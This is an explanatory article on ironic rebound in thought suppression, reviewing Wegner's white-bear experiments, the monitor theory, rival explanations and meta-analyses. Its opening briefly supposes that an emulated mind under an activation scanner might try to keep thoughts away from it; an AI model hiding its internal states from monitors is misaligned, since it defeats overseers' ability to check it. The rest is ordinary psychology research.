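# Ironic rebound: whether suppressing a monitored thought brings it back, in humans and in digital minds

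## What happens when people try not to think of something

Ironic rebound is the return of a thought that a person has been trying to suppress. Someone who tries not to think of a white bear for five minutes, then stops trying, thinks of white bears more often than someone who never tried. Daniel Wegner, an American social psychologist, and a few colleagues began studying the effect in the laboratory in the 1980s. According to Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*, a page that collects Wegner's papers, Dostoyevsky posed the white bear problem in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* in 1863; Wegner and his co-authors originally told it as a story about the young Dostoyevsky daring his brother not to think of a white bear.

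People often try not to think of something, such as a worry, cigarettes while giving up smoking, or a former lover. There were hints that this goes badly before Wegner's work. In 1940 the psychologist D. V. McGranahan told people to avoid colour words when giving associations to other words, and they often produced colours anyway, even under threat of electric shock. Thought-stopping, a therapy for obsessions that dates from the 1960s, seemed to work no better than leaving patients alone. Before Wegner, nobody had named one harmless thought, forbidden it, and counted how often it came.

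The question now also applies to minds that run on computers. An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour; no one has yet made one. A scanner is an external device or program that reads a mind's states. In a language model, it would read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. An emulated person under a scanner might have far stronger reasons than any dieter to keep certain thoughts away, so it matters whether suppression works or backfires. But nearly all the evidence on rebound comes from ordinary people in laboratories.

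### What counts as suppression

Thought suppression means deliberately trying to keep a particular thought, called the target thought, out of consciousness. Each unwanted occurrence of that thought is called an intrusion. Niczyporuk (2025), in *Thought Suppression and Distraction*, adds that the person must be largely aware of making the effort, and must make it when the thought is likely to occur or has just occurred. The timing condition excludes long-range precautions, such as avoiding a street that brings back a bad memory. The awareness condition separates suppression from repression, the unconscious blocking of thoughts that Freud made famous, although Niczyporuk treats the two as ends of one scale.

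Keeping silent about a thought is different from suppressing it. A person with a secret can think about it all day without mentioning it, so an experimenter who counts only spoken words will mistake silence for suppression.

Forgetting differs too, because it concerns what memory can deliver later. In studies of directed forgetting, an experimenter tells people to forget something they have learned and then tests whether they can recall it. What passed through their minds in between goes unrecorded. Wegner blamed Freud's influence for this habit of looking for suppression only in the marks it leaves on memory. (A separate tradition, which the psychologist Michael Anderson began, has people stop a learned memory at the moment its reminder appears, and its results are kinder to suppression.)

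Successful suppression is most easily confused with simple inattention. Most people get through most days without thinking of white bears, and they do nothing to bring that about. Someone trying to suppress the thought may also be free of it at a given moment, but their plan to avoid it includes the thought of a white bear. To carry out the plan completely, they would have to suppress the plan as well, which would leave nothing to carry out. Freud avoided this puzzle by assigning suppression to the unconscious, which could know what to keep out while consciousness did not. Wegner wanted to see what happens when people try to suppress a thought consciously.

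Distraction is the hardest to distinguish from suppression, since most people suppress a thought by thinking of something else. Niczyporuk concludes that the two overlap so heavily that their opposite reputations (distraction healthy, suppression harmful) have little basis in research or theory. One difference she draws matters for scanning. A person can distract somebody else, but only the person who has a thought can aim to suppress it. An experimenter, or a scanner with penalties attached, can give someone a reason to suppress a thought, but that person still has to adopt the aim.

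### Two effects and two comparison groups

Suppressing a thought can make it more frequent at two different times. Immediate enhancement means that people have more target thoughts during suppression than a comparison group has over the same period. Rebound means that they have more target thoughts after suppression ends than people who had not suppressed. Either can happen without the other. Both require a comparison, because a thought that came back five times might have come back just as often without suppression.

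Researchers have used two kinds of comparison group. In one, the experimenter tells people to think of the target, an instruction usually called "expression". In the other, people are free to think of anything and report the target if it comes to mind.

Testing for immediate enhancement requires comparing people who suppress a thought with the free-thinking group. People who are trying to think of white bears will think of them so often that people trying to avoid them will always look successful by comparison, even if the effort makes the thought more frequent. The free-thinking group must also hear about the bear and report thoughts of it in the same way. Otherwise the experiment measures only the effect of mentioning bears, which is considerable because hardly anyone thinks of them unprompted.

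The told-to-think group is at least usable for studying rebound. An experimenter can have one group suppress thoughts of the bear and then express them, have another group express them without having suppressed, and compare the two periods of expression. But the later period invites people to think of the bear, so a higher count means that bear thoughts come more readily on request. People usually worry that the thought will come back uninvited, and to test that, the experimenter must leave both groups free to think about anything in the later period. The order of the periods is also a problem. If the told-to-think group expresses first, it does so earlier in the session than the suppressors. If it expresses twice, its members begin the second round having already used up much of what they had to say about bears.

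### The white-bear experiments

*Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), reports two experiments. The first involved two groups of 17 students at Trinity University in San Antonio. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and, after a practice run, said aloud everything that came to mind for two five-minute periods. One group tried not to think of a white bear in the first period and tried to think of one in the second. The other group did the reverse. In both periods, the students rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one.

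Coders listened to the tapes and counted bells that came with a spoken mention, bells alone, and mentions alone. Wegner and colleagues report these three counts separately for each group. The table gives their sums, along with the totals from the second experiment.

| Group | While trying not to think of it | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, suppressed first | 6.30 | 22.06 |
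| Experiment 1, expressed first | 7.27 | 16.38 |
| Experiment 2, suppressed first | 9.17 | 34.05 |
| Experiment 2, suppressed first, with a red Volkswagen | 5.94 | 21.00 |
| Experiment 2, expressed first | 4.13 | 15.47 |

No student fully suppressed the thought. Those in Experiment 1 had a bear thought more than once a minute while trying to have none. Similar figures have been repeated since, and Wegner (2009) gave about once a minute as the usual rate, with thoughts returning for days in extreme cases. This is evidence that suppression is incomplete, but it does not show whether trying to suppress a thought makes it more frequent during the attempt (immediate enhancement), because neither experiment had a free-thinking group. Students given no instruction, but freshly reminded of white bears and with a bell in front of them, might have rung it less often or more.

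The rebound is the difference between 22 and 16 in the right-hand column. It was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p < .05, with 17 people in each group). The change in ringing over the five minutes also suggests a rebound. Students who expressed the thought after suppressing it rang the bell faster as the period went on, whereas the ringing slowed in each of the other three periods, as one would expect if people were getting bored.

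On the tapes, many students announced a strategy early, such as thinking about something else, and it worked while they kept talking. Thoughts of the bear came when they had finished a sentence or a train of thought and gone quiet. In the suppressors' first period, about three quarters of the recorded intrusions were a bell ring with no mention of the bear, compared with roughly a third when the same students were trying to think of it. Trying to suppress the bear therefore reduced their mentions of it more than their thoughts of it.

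The bell may undercount intrusions, because a student has to notice the thought and be willing to admit it. In an unpublished follow-up with Carter, Wegner and Schneider found that students who had no practice at thinking aloud reported fewer intrusions. They suggested that people need to feel comfortable before they admit failing. In another follow-up, Shackelford, Wegner and Schneider removed the bell for one group of ten students and the speaking for another. Intrusions barely correlated with later expression, as with the original suppressors, and they took this as a sign that the bell had not caused the rebound. But all the groups in that follow-up suppressed first, so it could not itself show a rebound.

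Wegner and colleagues considered two existing theories and rejected both. Reactance theory holds that people want whatever someone has forbidden them, so the ban would have made bears attractive. But the students who were first told to think of bears should then have rebelled against that order by avoiding them more easily in the next period, and they suppressed no better than the other group. Self-perception theory holds that people infer their tastes from their own behaviour, so a student who keeps thinking of bears despite a ban might conclude that bears are interesting. The students who failed most at suppressing should therefore have rebounded most, but across the 17 suppressors the correlation between the two counts was −.10. This is weak evidence against the theory, since a sample of 17 cannot rule out a true correlation as high as about +.40.

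Experiment 2 repeated both conditions and added a third, in which students also suppressed first but were told to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. Suppressing a thought with one substitute fixed in advance is called focused distraction. Five tapes were inaudible, which left 49 students.

The rebound was larger this time, with 34.05 thoughts after suppression compared with 15.47 without it. With the Volkswagen, the count fell to 21.00, which was reliably lower than after plain suppression and not reliably higher than among students who had expressed from the start. The time students spent talking about bears followed the same pattern, at about 116 seconds after plain suppression and 65 seconds in each of the other groups, but this difference just missed significance. The Volkswagen did not reliably make suppression itself easier, and its benefit came afterwards.

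In the left-hand column, the plain suppressors also had more intrusions while suppressing, about nine, against about four in the students who expressed first and suppressed second. Wegner and colleagues saw that this group may just have contained people readier to report a bear thought. The problem looks worse than they allowed, because the plain suppressors reported about twice as many thoughts as the students who expressed first in both columns, and a group readier to ring the bell would produce that pattern. They replied that the durations show no such excess. The plain suppressors spent slightly less time on the bear during suppression than the others did, and still talked about it for longest afterwards. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the measure that missed significance. Experiment 1 avoids the problem, since its two groups had intrusions at about the same rate while suppressing.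 So the smaller rebound is the more reliable one, and the larger one, on which the test of focused distraction depends, is open to doubt. Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results, and Niczyporuk's summary is that it replicates poorly.

### Negative cueing

Wegner and colleagues proposed that the rebound comes from what they called negative cueing, in which each distracter becomes linked to the target thought because the person chose it for not being the target.

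A student told not to think of a white bear knows what to avoid but not what to think about instead, so the student picks something nearby, such as the light switch. The student soon loses interest in it and remembers the task, which brings back the white bear. The student then tries the carpet, then this evening's plans, and each new distraction comes to mind just after the bear did. After five minutes, much of the room and of the student's recent memory is faintly associated with bears.

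While the ban lasts, the associations are too weak to do much. When the experimenter lifts it and asks the student to think about bears, almost anything the student looks at can bring one to mind, so the thoughts don't taper off as they normally would. A student who is asked to think about bears from the start doesn't build up these reminders, because the thoughts lead to things already connected with bears, such as the North Pole, the zoo and big black noses, and not to objects in the room, such as the light switch.

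The account explains why focused distraction reduces the rebound. Using one substitute instead of dozens creates only one new reminder, and red Volkswagens are not usually in view after the experiment. The account also fits the finding that thinking of the Volkswagen helped later but not during suppression, because a single dull substitute is no more absorbing than a string of them. However, if thinking of the Volkswagen protects people, those who did it most should have rebounded least. Among the 17 students in that group, the relation, if anything, ran the other way (a partial correlation of .33, not significant). Wegner and colleagues could not say whether this was a real anomaly or noise from a small group.

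Negative cueing also predicts that the rebound should weaken when a person suppresses a thought in one place and then moves somewhere else, because the reminders are in the surroundings and the person should leave most of them behind. Wegner and colleagues suggested that the relief people feel from old worries when they travel may be an everyday example.

### Surroundings and moods as reminders

Wegner, Schneider, Knutson and McMahon tested the prediction with slide shows, as summarised in *The Role of Thought Suppression in the Bonding of Thought and Mood* (Wenzlaff, Klein and Wegner, 1991). People suppressed a thought while watching slides on one theme, such as classroom scenes, and then tried to think of it while watching slides on another, such as household appliances. No rebound appeared, but when the classroom slides returned during a further period of expression, people thought of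 it often. If the rebound had simply faded with time, it would not have reappeared with the old slides. The tapes also supported the account. People talked more about the slides while suppressing than while expressing, and later mentions of the slides went along with the rebound.

Wenzlaff and colleagues reasoned that a mood, like a room, could become a reminder of a suppressed thought. A sad person looking for something else to think about will tend to find sad things, so sadness should become a reminder of whatever the person was avoiding. In their first experiment, 112 students wrote down their thoughts for nine minutes, making a check mark whenever they thought of a white bear. Half tried to think of it and half tried not to. Throughout, half of the students heard upbeat music (Brazilian pop or jazzed-up Bach) and half heard sombre music (Prokofiev or Keith Jarrett). After 15 minutes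 of anagrams, everyone tried to think of the bear while listening to music meant to produce the same mood as before or the opposite one. No student heard the same recording twice, so the tune itself could not be the reminder.

The music shifted mood ratings by only about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but that was enough to have an effect. When students were suppressing, the thoughts they wrote down next to a bear mention tended to match the mood of the music. This happened much less when students were trying to think of the bear. In the later period, suppressors whose mood matched their earlier one mentioned the bear reliably more than suppressors whose mood had changed. Among students who had tried to think of the bear from the start, matching moods made no difference. Suppression therefore seems to create the link between thought and mood, since merely thinking of bears while sad did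 not. A change of mood reduced the rebound, whereas the change of slides had removed it. This may be because moods are weaker cues than scenery, or because students whose mood changed were still sitting in the same room.

A second experiment, with 84 students, tested whether the thought could bring back the mood. Students suppressed or expressed the bear to cheerful, sombre or neutral music, did anagrams, and then all tried to think of the bear in silence. Those who had suppressed to sombre music ended up gloomier than any other group, and those who had suppressed to cheerful music ended up happier. Thinking of the bear had brought back the earlier mood. Wenzlaff and colleagues reasoned that because people outside a laboratory mostly suppress unpleasant thoughts in unpleasant moods, a bad mood could come to remind them of everything they have tried to shut out while feeling that way, and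 each of those thoughts could in turn bring the mood back.

Their data also conflict with the 1987 account. Wegner and colleagues had suggested that the people who suppress most successfully might be the most vulnerable afterwards. But among suppressors whose mood stayed the same, Wenzlaff and colleagues found that those with more intrusions during suppression mentioned the bear more later (a correlation of .54 in a group of 28). Negative cueing explains this easily, because each intrusion is a chance to link another distracter to the bear. But then the near-zero correlation of 1987, which Wegner and colleagues had used against self-perception theory, should have counted against negative cueing too.

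The order problem also affects the second mood experiment. Students who had suppressed thoughts of the bear went on to mention it 22.60 times, against 15.45 for students expressing for the second time, and Wenzlaff and colleagues count the difference as rebound. But the second group had mentioned it 22.38 times in their first nine minutes. Compared with people new to the task, as in the 1987 study, the suppressors showed almost no rebound, and the gap looks like the second-time expressers running out of things to say. The rebound could still be real, since the suppressors were by then about half an hour into a tiring session and might otherwise have mentioned the bear fewer than 22 times, but we can't tell from this design. The effect of matching moods doesn't have this weakness, because Wenzlaff and colleagues compared suppressors with other suppressors at the same point in the session.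 The evidence that moods act as reminders of a suppressed thought is therefore rather firmer than the same laboratory's evidence that suppressing it produced a rebound at all.

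## Why watching for a thought might bring it back

Negative cueing explains how a thought could return once a person stops suppressing it. It explains little about why people fail while they are still trying, and nothing about why some fail within seconds, before they have gathered any distracters. Wegner proposed another theory for these cases in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). The theory also applies to people trying to concentrate, cheer themselves up or fall asleep. Wegner argued that each attempt starts two mental processes, and that one undermines the attempt whenever the other weakens.

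### The operating process and the monitor

The operating process searches for mental contents that fit the goal. For someone avoiding the thought of a white bear, almost anything else will do, such as the light switch or this evening's dinner. The person is aware of this search and experiences it as trying. It takes effort, and a distraction can interrupt or end it.

Because the search can lapse, the person also needs a way to notice lapses. The monitor does this by looking for the unwanted thought, in this case the bear. In *Why the Mind Wanders*, Wegner describes the monitor as unconscious and undemanding. It checks memories and perceptions that have not yet reached awareness, and when it finds a bear among them, it restarts the operating process. It runs for as long as the person intends to keep the thought out, regardless of how much effort they make.

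Wegner assumed that searching for an idea makes it more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more easily, as a recently read word does. So the monitor makes thoughts of bears slightly more accessible by looking for them. Usually this matters little, because the operating process supplies far more material than the monitor does. Under cognitive load, such as having to remember a number or answer quickly, a person has less attention for finding distracters, but the monitor needs hardly any attention and keeps running. Thoughts of bears are then as accessible as before but compete with fewer other thoughts.

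The theory makes a similar prediction about concentration. When a person tries to keep one thing in mind, the monitor searches for everything else, so under mental load the person should become more alert to distractions as well as worse at the task. Wegner expected this effect to be weaker than the one in suppression, because it is easier to search for one definite thing than for anything else, and because the forbidden thought, when it appears, clearly reminds the person what they were supposed to be doing.

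### An illustration with invented numbers

The argument is easier to check with figures, which here are made up. Suppose a person has one thought every five seconds, or 60 in five minutes. (The pace is plausible. The psychologist James Pennebaker asked people to clear their minds for 30 seconds, and they reported 5.29 thoughts on average.) Suppose also that thoughts compete for each slot and win in proportion to their strength. Ordinary thoughts have a combined strength of 9, and the bear, which the experimenter has just mentioned, has a strength of 1. Suppression does two things. The monitor adds 2 to the bear, and the operating process adds distracters, whose strength depends on how much attention the person can spare. The share of bear thoughts is then:

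(1 + monitor) ÷ (1 + monitor + 9 + distracters)

| Situation | Monitor | Distracters | Share of bear thoughts | Bear thoughts in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to think of anything | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 6 |
| Suppressing with full attention | 2 | 48 | 3/60 | 3 |
| Suppressing under heavy load | 2 | 8 | 3/20 | 9 |
| Effort has stopped, monitor still running | 2 | 0 | 3/12 | 15 |

With full attention, suppression halves the number of bear thoughts. Under heavy load, the person has 50% more of them than someone who isn't trying to suppress them, although the monitor has not changed. The two have the same number when distracter strength is 18. A milder load that left distracters at 28 would produce 4.5 bear thoughts, more than with full attention but fewer than the free thinker has. Finding more intrusions with load than without it is therefore not enough to show immediate enhancement.

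The illustration depends on the monitor needing no attention. If load also disabled the monitor but left distracters at 8, the share would be 1/18, or about three bear thoughts in five minutes, and the busy person would suppress nearly as well as a person with full attention.

The last row describes someone who is too tired to keep looking for distracters but still wants to keep the thought out. It fits the rebound less well. Wegner describes the monitor as running only while the person intends to control the thought, and that intention should end when the experimenter lifts the ban. The person would then return to the top row, with six bear thoughts and no rebound. For the theory to predict a rebound, either the monitor must keep running for a while after the ban, or the thought must stay accessible for some time after the search stops. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness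 of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reads the theory as covering the rebound. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, explain the rebound mainly by negative cueing, and add raised accessibility as a further cause when people have suppressed under load. Using negative cueing to explain most of the rebound seems better, and it makes failure under load the real test of the monitor.

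### Experiments that added a load

Wegner and Ralph Erber had run that test before the full theory appeared, in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992). In their first experiment, people tried either to think of a target word, such as "house", or not to think of it. Meanwhile they gave associations to prompts, some related to the target ("home") and some not ("adult"). Some people had to answer under time pressure, which served as the load.

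People trying not to think of "house" often blurted it out in response to "home" when they were under time pressure. They did so more often than suppressors who could take their time, and more often than people under the same pressure who were trying to think of "house". Suppressors normally produce the thought less often than people told to think of it. Wegner and Erber called the effect they found under time pressure hyperaccessibility.

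Part of the result has a simpler explanation. "House" is an obvious answer to "home", and a hurried person may just fail to censor it. But that should only bring suppressors up to the normal rate, and there is no obvious reason why it would make them say "house" more often than people who are deliberately thinking of it. Wegner's explanation is that time pressure pushed the two groups in opposite directions, since it also made concentrators less able to keep "house" in mind and left their monitor searching for anything else. If so, the gap between the groups combines two ironic effects. Wegner and Erber compared suppression only with concentration, so their experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from suppression.

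Their second experiment used a measure that is harder to censor, the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and try to ignore its meaning. They are slightly slower when the meaning is already on their mind, as with their own name. Suppressors under high load were slower to name the colour of the target word than that of unrelated words or related words such as "home". Suppressors under low load showed no such difference, nor did people concentrating on the target under either load.

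This is good evidence that load and suppression together make a word more intrusive. It is less clear that the cause is a monitor priming the word. The target appeared on a screen, and someone trying hard to avoid "house" might well be startled to see it in print, whether or not it had been about to come to mind. Also, people concentrating under high load were not slowed by words other than the target. Wegner acknowledged that the theory predicts at least a small effect there, and that its absence called for further work.

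A year later, Wegner, Erber and Zanakos (1993), in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought*, did find it. People wrote for five minutes about a personal success or failure, then either thought about the episode or tried not to while naming the colours of 72 words. Eight of these were the target word ("success" or "failure"). Before each word, they saw a two-digit or five-digit number to remember. People thinking about their episode under the heavier load named the colours of unrelated words more slowly than those of the target. Wegner pointed out that if load had simply made them forget their instructions, they would have been equally fast on both kinds of word, but the order was reversed. That argument is sound, but the effect has appeared in only one of these two experiments.

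In another experiment in the 1993 paper, people remembered a happy or sad event and then tried to feel better, tried to feel worse, or received no instruction. Those who tried to change their mood succeeded if they had no mental load, but those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction.

A study of prejudice by Wegner, Erber and Bowman (1994) has the best comparison group in this series. People completed sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are...". Half were told to avoid being sexist and half got no special instructions, a baseline that the word-association experiment lacked. With ten seconds to answer, the people trying not to be sexist gave fewer sexist completions than the baseline group. When they had to answer at once, they gave more. The illustration above shows the same pattern, in which suppression helps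 at full attention and does harm under load. However, the study measured spoken remarks, and a person can make a sexist remark without having dwelt on a sexist thought. The theory treats the two alike, but the 1987 tapes, on which bells often rang without any mention of the bear, suggest that thoughts and remarks don't always occur together.

### Whether the monitor has to think of the bear

Wegner argues that the search is unconscious, which is how the monitor could look for white bears without the person already thinking of one. The monitor needs a specification of its target to match against whatever comes to mind, but having a specification is different from having the thought. Similarly, people at a noisy party notice their own name from across the room without having repeated it to themselves all evening.

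This removes much of the puzzle about how a plan to suppress a thought can contain that thought. But a description of the thought is not enough to make suppression backfire. Backfiring also requires that searching for an idea primes it. A mind could in principle compare incoming thoughts with a description of white bears without making that description more accessible. Mental load would make suppression less effective in such a mind, but could not make it worse than not trying. So the theory makes an empirical claim about human search, and it needs evidence that the suppressed idea becomes more active.

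Bell counts cannot settle this, because they record only conscious thoughts, and the monitor should have an effect whether or not a thought breaks through. Wegner, Shortt, Blake and Page (1990) instead measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. People told not to think about sex reacted about as strongly as people told to think about it. The suppressors were therefore not calm, but the cause is unclear, since effort and embarrassment also make people sweat.

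Giuliano and Wicha (2010) looked for the activation more directly by recording the brain's electrical responses during suppression, so that people did not have to notice or admit a forbidden thought. They reported signs that the meaning of the suppressed idea was active. Niczyporuk groups their study with others that replaced self-report with more objective measures, such as lexical decision, in which people judge as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. These studies usually confirm the paradoxical effects, but many do not check whether the objective measure matches the thoughts people report. Where researchers have checked, the two do not consistently agree. Niczyporuk concludes that it is uncertain what such measures capture.

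Wegner's theory can explain this, because an idea that the monitor keeps primed need not become conscious often. The measures should therefore disagree somewhat, and a brain response to "white bear" could be real in someone who reports no bear thoughts. But that response is evidence that the idea is primed, and it cannot replace a count of intrusions. If priming did not lead to more intrusions even under mental load, the theory would be in doubt.

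Wegner also pointed to evidence that the brain has a general system for noticing errors. When people make a mistake in a reaction-time task, electrodes on the scalp above the front and middle of the brain record a sharp electrical change that peaks about a tenth of a second after the muscles begin the wrong movement. The change is larger when people are trying to be accurate. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients with massive frontal damage who seemed to lack any such system. Asked to squeeze a bulb three times, a patient might squeeze six times, or not at all, and then report having done it correctly. These observations make an error detector plausible, but they don't bear on the claim that watching for a thought can bring it back. The electrical response comes after the mistake has begun, and no one showed that looking out for mistakes made them more likely. Wegner noted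 that nobody had yet done brain research to test his theory.

### Other reasons a forbidden thought might return

Several rival explanations don't assume a monitor that primes the thought. They fit much of the same data as Wegner's explanation but differ on what should stop the thought from returning.

| Explanation | Why the thought keeps coming | What should make it come less |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Searching for the thought makes it more accessible | Less load, or giving up the intention to suppress |
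| Reactance | The ban makes the person want the thought back | Permission to have the thought, or choosing the goal oneself |
| Inferred motivation | The person takes intrusions as a sign of wanting the thought | Something else to blame for the intrusions |
| Self-reinforcement | Each arrival strengthens the thought, even if the person rejects it at once | Keeping the thought from arriving in the first place |

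#### Reactance

Wegner dismissed reactance in 1987 because he reasoned that an order to think of bears should provoke as much resistance as an order not to. Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, replied that he had never tested this, and that people do resent prohibitions more. In a pilot study, students told not to eat some candy rated their loss of freedom at 6.81 on a nine-point scale, against 5.80 for students told nothing. Students told to eat the candy felt no more restricted in eating other foods than uninstructed students (4.28 against 4.39). Wallaert and colleagues explained the asymmetry with Wegner's own point about searches. Someone can defy "don't think of a white bear" by thinking of one, but has only a vague alternative when defying "think of a white bear".

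They also used a model called attentional myopia to explain why load makes things worse. On this model, a busy person can attend only to the strongest pull in a situation. If the ban has created a strong urge to think of the bear, load crowds out the weaker wish to comply. The model therefore predicts that load will do little harm if the urge is weak from the start.

To weaken the urge, Wallaert and colleagues added "but of course if you need to, feel free" to the instruction. In the main experiment, 108 undergraduates wrote down their thoughts for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and made a check mark whenever they thought of one. Half had the standard instruction and half the permissive one. Within each half, some students had to remember one digit and others nine.

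| Instruction | One digit | Nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| Try not to think of a white bear | 3.19 | 6.00 |
| The same, with permission to think of it if needed | 2.77 | 3.19 |

Under the standard instruction, the heavier load nearly doubled the number of bear thoughts. With permission, the heavier load made no reliable difference, even though the two groups remembered the nine-digit number equally well. The interaction between load and instruction was statistically significant, but only modestly so (p = .040).

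The result is hard to explain if load alone decides the outcome, but Wegner's theory can accommodate it. In a follow-up with 339 people, those who had permission reported trying less hard not to think of the bear (4.53 against 5.23 on a nine-point scale). Wallaert and colleagues took this as a sign that suppression had become easier. That is possible, but permission may also have weakened the intention to suppress. In Wegner's theory the monitor depends on that intention, so people who partly give up the goal should monitor less. The experiment also lacked a free-thinking group, so it is unclear whether the students with six bear thoughts would have had fewer if they had not tried to suppress them. And it measured only the period of suppression, so it does not directly test the rebound.

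Studying people who choose for themselves to suppress a thought would separate the two theories better. Wallaert and colleagues predict little reactance, and so little failure, in these people, while on Wegner's account it shouldn't matter who set the goal. The prejudice study weakly favours Wegner. People low in sexist attitudes presumably had their own reasons for not wanting to sound sexist, yet under time pressure the instruction backfired on them as it did on the others. The support is weak because the experimenter still gave the instruction, and people may resent being told to do what they already do. Kelly and Nauta found that people who are generally quick to resist control had more intrusions of a thought they were told to suppress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

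#### Inferred motivation

Jens Förster and Nira Liberman proposed that people who keep thinking of something they are trying to avoid, such as white bears, may conclude that they want to think about it. This inferred wish would then cause the rebound once they are free to think about it again. The idea resembles the self-perception account that Wegner rejected in 1987, and it faces the same conflicting evidence about whether people who fail more at suppressing a thought also rebound more.

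The motivational model predicts that the rebound should shrink if people have some other explanation for their intrusions, such as a noisy room or a hard task. A monitor should go on priming the thought whatever the person believes about the cause. *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation* (Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth, 2014) explored a related idea, that having an outside cause to blame may make it easier for people to suppress thoughts of being judged. According to Niczyporuk, the motivational model explains certain findings that fit poorly with Wegner's theory. But it depends on earlier failures to suppress the thought, as Wallaert and colleagues observe, so it cannot explain why someone thinks of a bear in the first few seconds.

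Förster and Liberman have also suggested that the inference may start from the instruction itself. People may reason that nobody would ask them to avoid white bears unless white bears were likely to come to mind. Wallaert and colleagues tried to rule this out for their own results by asking 78 judges how far the experimenter expected participants to want to think of a bear. The judges rated this expectation slightly higher for the permissive instruction than for the standard one, the opposite of what this explanation predicts, though the difference was not significant. This test does not address the main version of the model. Students who had permission could attribute an intrusion to the permission, and so had less reason to conclude that they secretly wanted it.

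#### Self-reinforcing thoughts

On the remaining account, the intrusions themselves cause the rebound. A thought gets stronger each time it comes to mind, even if the person rejects it immediately. If people mostly deal with unwanted thoughts after they arrive, each intrusion makes the next one more likely.

In *If you don't let it in, you don't have to get it out* (2022), Isaac Fradkin and Eran Eldar repeatedly showed people the same cue words, asked for an association each time, and forbade them to repeat one. Thinking of an old answer and rejecting it before finding another takes longer than keeping the old answer from coming to mind at all, so response times can show which method people use. Fradkin and Eldar fitted a model of how people run through possible associations and concluded that people primarily react to unwanted thoughts once they have occurred. They also found that people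 could act in advance to some extent, by partly limiting how much repetition strengthened a thought and by avoiding getting stuck in a loop on a single thought.

If this is how suppression generally works, the mind needs only to recognise an unwanted thought when it arrives, and recognising it need not prime anything. This account differs most sharply from Wegner's in what it predicts for people who succeed. Someone who gets through five minutes without thinking of the bear should show no heightened readiness to think of it, because the thought never arrived and so was never strengthened. On Wegner's account they should, because the monitor would have been priming the bear throughout. Researchers could test this by analysing the most successful suppressors separately, using measures such as colour naming that don't depend on the thought becoming conscious. Fradkin and Eldar's task can't settle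 the question, because it cued each unwanted answer, whereas a student alone with a tape recorder gets no cue.

### Whether the theory can be refuted

The monitor theory predicts that suppression works when people have attention to spare, so successful suppression under those conditions is not evidence against it. If an experiment adds a mental load and suppression still doesn't backfire, a defender can reply that the load was too light. If defenders can always give that reply, no result can count against the theory.

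Wegner had made load central to his theory by 1994, so he did not add it to explain away later results. Two pooled analyses of the literature, published in 2001 and 2012, found that people have fewer target thoughts while suppressing than while concentrating. Wang and colleagues objected that these analyses had not tested Wegner's claim because they had not separated experiments with load from those without it. They then predicted that suppression would backfire in the studies with load and would have no effect, or would help, in the rest. This was a reasonable way to defend the theory because the prediction could have failed.

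A weakness of Wegner's theory is that he gave no way of deciding in advance how much load is enough. In the illustration, distracters must fall from 48 to below 18 before suppression does worse than not trying, and nobody has measured the equivalent figures in a person. A load can also be too heavy. Wegner allowed that people may be too tired or distracted to form the intention to control their thoughts, in which case no monitor starts. Wallaert and colleagues likewise note that very demanding tasks can stop people from attending to anything else. A null result can therefore be explained by too little load or too much, so it counts against the theory only in a middle range of unknown width.

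Researchers could narrow this range by using several levels of load and measuring separately how well people are still producing distracters, for instance from recordings of people thinking aloud. The theory predicts that as load increases, intrusions should rise above the level of a free-thinking group, then fall back towards it once people stop trying to suppress the thought. If people clearly stopped producing distracters while still trying to suppress the thought, but had fewer intrusions than the free-thinking group, the level of load could no longer explain the lack of rebound. The theory would also fail if load weakened the monitor as much as the operating process.

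## How well the rebound has been replicated

Psychologists have repeated the white-bear experiment many times since 1987, with bears and with other thoughts. Some found a clear rebound, some found no difference, and some found that people who had suppressed a thought had it less often afterwards than people who had not. Most of these experiments are too small to settle the question alone, so reviewers have used meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into one average and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones.

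The averages are reported as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals within a group differ). If people who suppressed a thought later have it 20 times on average, the comparison group has it 18 times, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2. A positive d in this literature means that suppression backfired. If you pick one person at random from each group, the suppressor will have more target thoughts half the time when d is 0 and about 55% of the time when d is 0.19, assuming the scores in both groups follow a bell-shaped curve.

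The first of the three main meta-analyses, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), found a small to moderate rebound, whose size depended on the thought and on how it was counted. People with clinical diagnoses did not rebound more than others, though few of the studies included such people. *Psychopathology and thought suppression* (Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012) also found a rebound on average. Neither meta-analysis found immediate enhancement.

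Wang and colleagues then separated the experiments that imposed a cognitive load from those that did not. They pooled 31 studies from 1987 to 2015, six of them unpublished dissertations or theses. Some studies supplied several comparisons, such as one for anxious people and one for people without anxiety, so there were 83 comparisons in all.

| Period | Load during suppression | Comparisons | People | Average d | 95% interval |
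|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression | Yes | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | No | 38 | 1,555 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| After suppression | Yes | 3 | 81 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |
| After suppression | Both combined | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

### During suppression

Without load, a random suppressor had more target thoughts than a random member of the comparison group only about 16% of the time (an effect size of −1.38). But the comparison group was told to think about the target, so this result doesn't show whether the suppressors would have had fewer target thoughts if they had not tried to suppress them.

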